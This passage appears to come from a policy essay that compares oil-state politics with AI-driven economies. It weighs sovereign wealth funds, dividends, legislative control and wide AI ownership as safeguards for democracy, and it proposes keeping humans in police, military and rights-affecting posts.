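If most of people's money comes from the government, a broad tax also gives them little to withhold. Even where people earn their own money, it takes discipline to keep a tax the government doesn't need. Life in Norway's *Has Norway Become Too Rich?* describes parties calling for lower taxes in a country that must now restrain itself when it "no longer has to".

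Drago and Laine suggest a sovereign wealth fund that owns shares in highly automated companies and must pay a set percentage directly to citizens. The best evidence for this idea comes from experiments in Uganda and Ghana, where people who heard that part of an oil fund belonged to them demanded about as much from leaders as taxpayers did. Many of the Mongolians who protested over stolen coal in 2022 owned shares in the state coal company. A fixed payment formula also keeps a president from spending that money on supporters.

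But a similar attempt in Peru did not make people feel that they owned the mining fees, and elderly Alaskans were less likely to vote after receiving their first bonus payment. Alaska's legislature can cut the annual dividend. Holmes fears that a society living on stipends would keep up its spending while "hollowing out citizenship". The evidence suggests that a dividend can make people care about public wealth, but it gives little reason to think that a dividend would let them defend their share if a government wanted it back.

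The contrast between Norway's oil fund and Venezuela's Fonden, which Chávez could spend as he chose, is the clearest support for putting the money under the legislature's control. Such control matters most when a lot of money arrives quickly, as it did in Venezuela after 2004.

However, a fund's protections depend on the legislature. Guyana's governing party used its majority to loosen the rules of the country's oil fund, and Timor-Leste's parliament approved withdrawals above the sustainable level almost every year. Timor-Leste remained democratic anyway, so strict saving does not seem essential to democracy. Restraint can also reduce goodwill toward a government. Ola Listhaug's *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway* likens the Norwegian fund to a growing cake that voters cannot eat. An AI fund would face the same complaint from people who had also lost their wages.

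Drago and Laine doubt that institutions alone will be enough, so they put more weight on spreading AI itself. They want cheap open models, AI systems that small businesses can adapt with their own knowledge, and eventually personal AI agents that earn income for their users. The state would tax these users rather than their agents, so it would again depend on many taxpayers. Tech Policy Press also treats ownership, and the control it brings, as a more fundamental issue than misinformation.

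The resource evidence supports this safeguard better than the other three. In the study by Masi and colleagues, oil and minerals weakened tax systems, but farming and forestry, which are spread across a country, did not. Argentina's soy farmers also forced their president to put an export tax to a vote in Congress, which rejected it.

Widely held assets don't always stay that way, though. Drago and Laine themselves mention that a few oligarchs quickly took over Russia's resources during its rapid move to a market economy in the 1990s. Mongolians own shares in their coal company but do not control it. Sharing ownership may also be harder for AI than for land, since the most capable models need data centres that few people can afford. Carvalho therefore emphasizes competition policy, which would stop the leading companies from buying up everyone else. People could also use open models to cause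 serious harm. Drago and Laine accept this and want governments to fund defences against engineered diseases and cyberattacks at the same time.

Drago and Laine propose banning AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards, and making courts and legislatures fast enough to check a president who uses AI. These measures would not keep people in the posts where they can refuse an illegal order. To do that, a democracy could require human officers in its police and army, and human officials wherever the state uses force or cancels someone's rights. The history of oil states can't show whether such a rule would work, because every oil state so far has needed people for these jobs.
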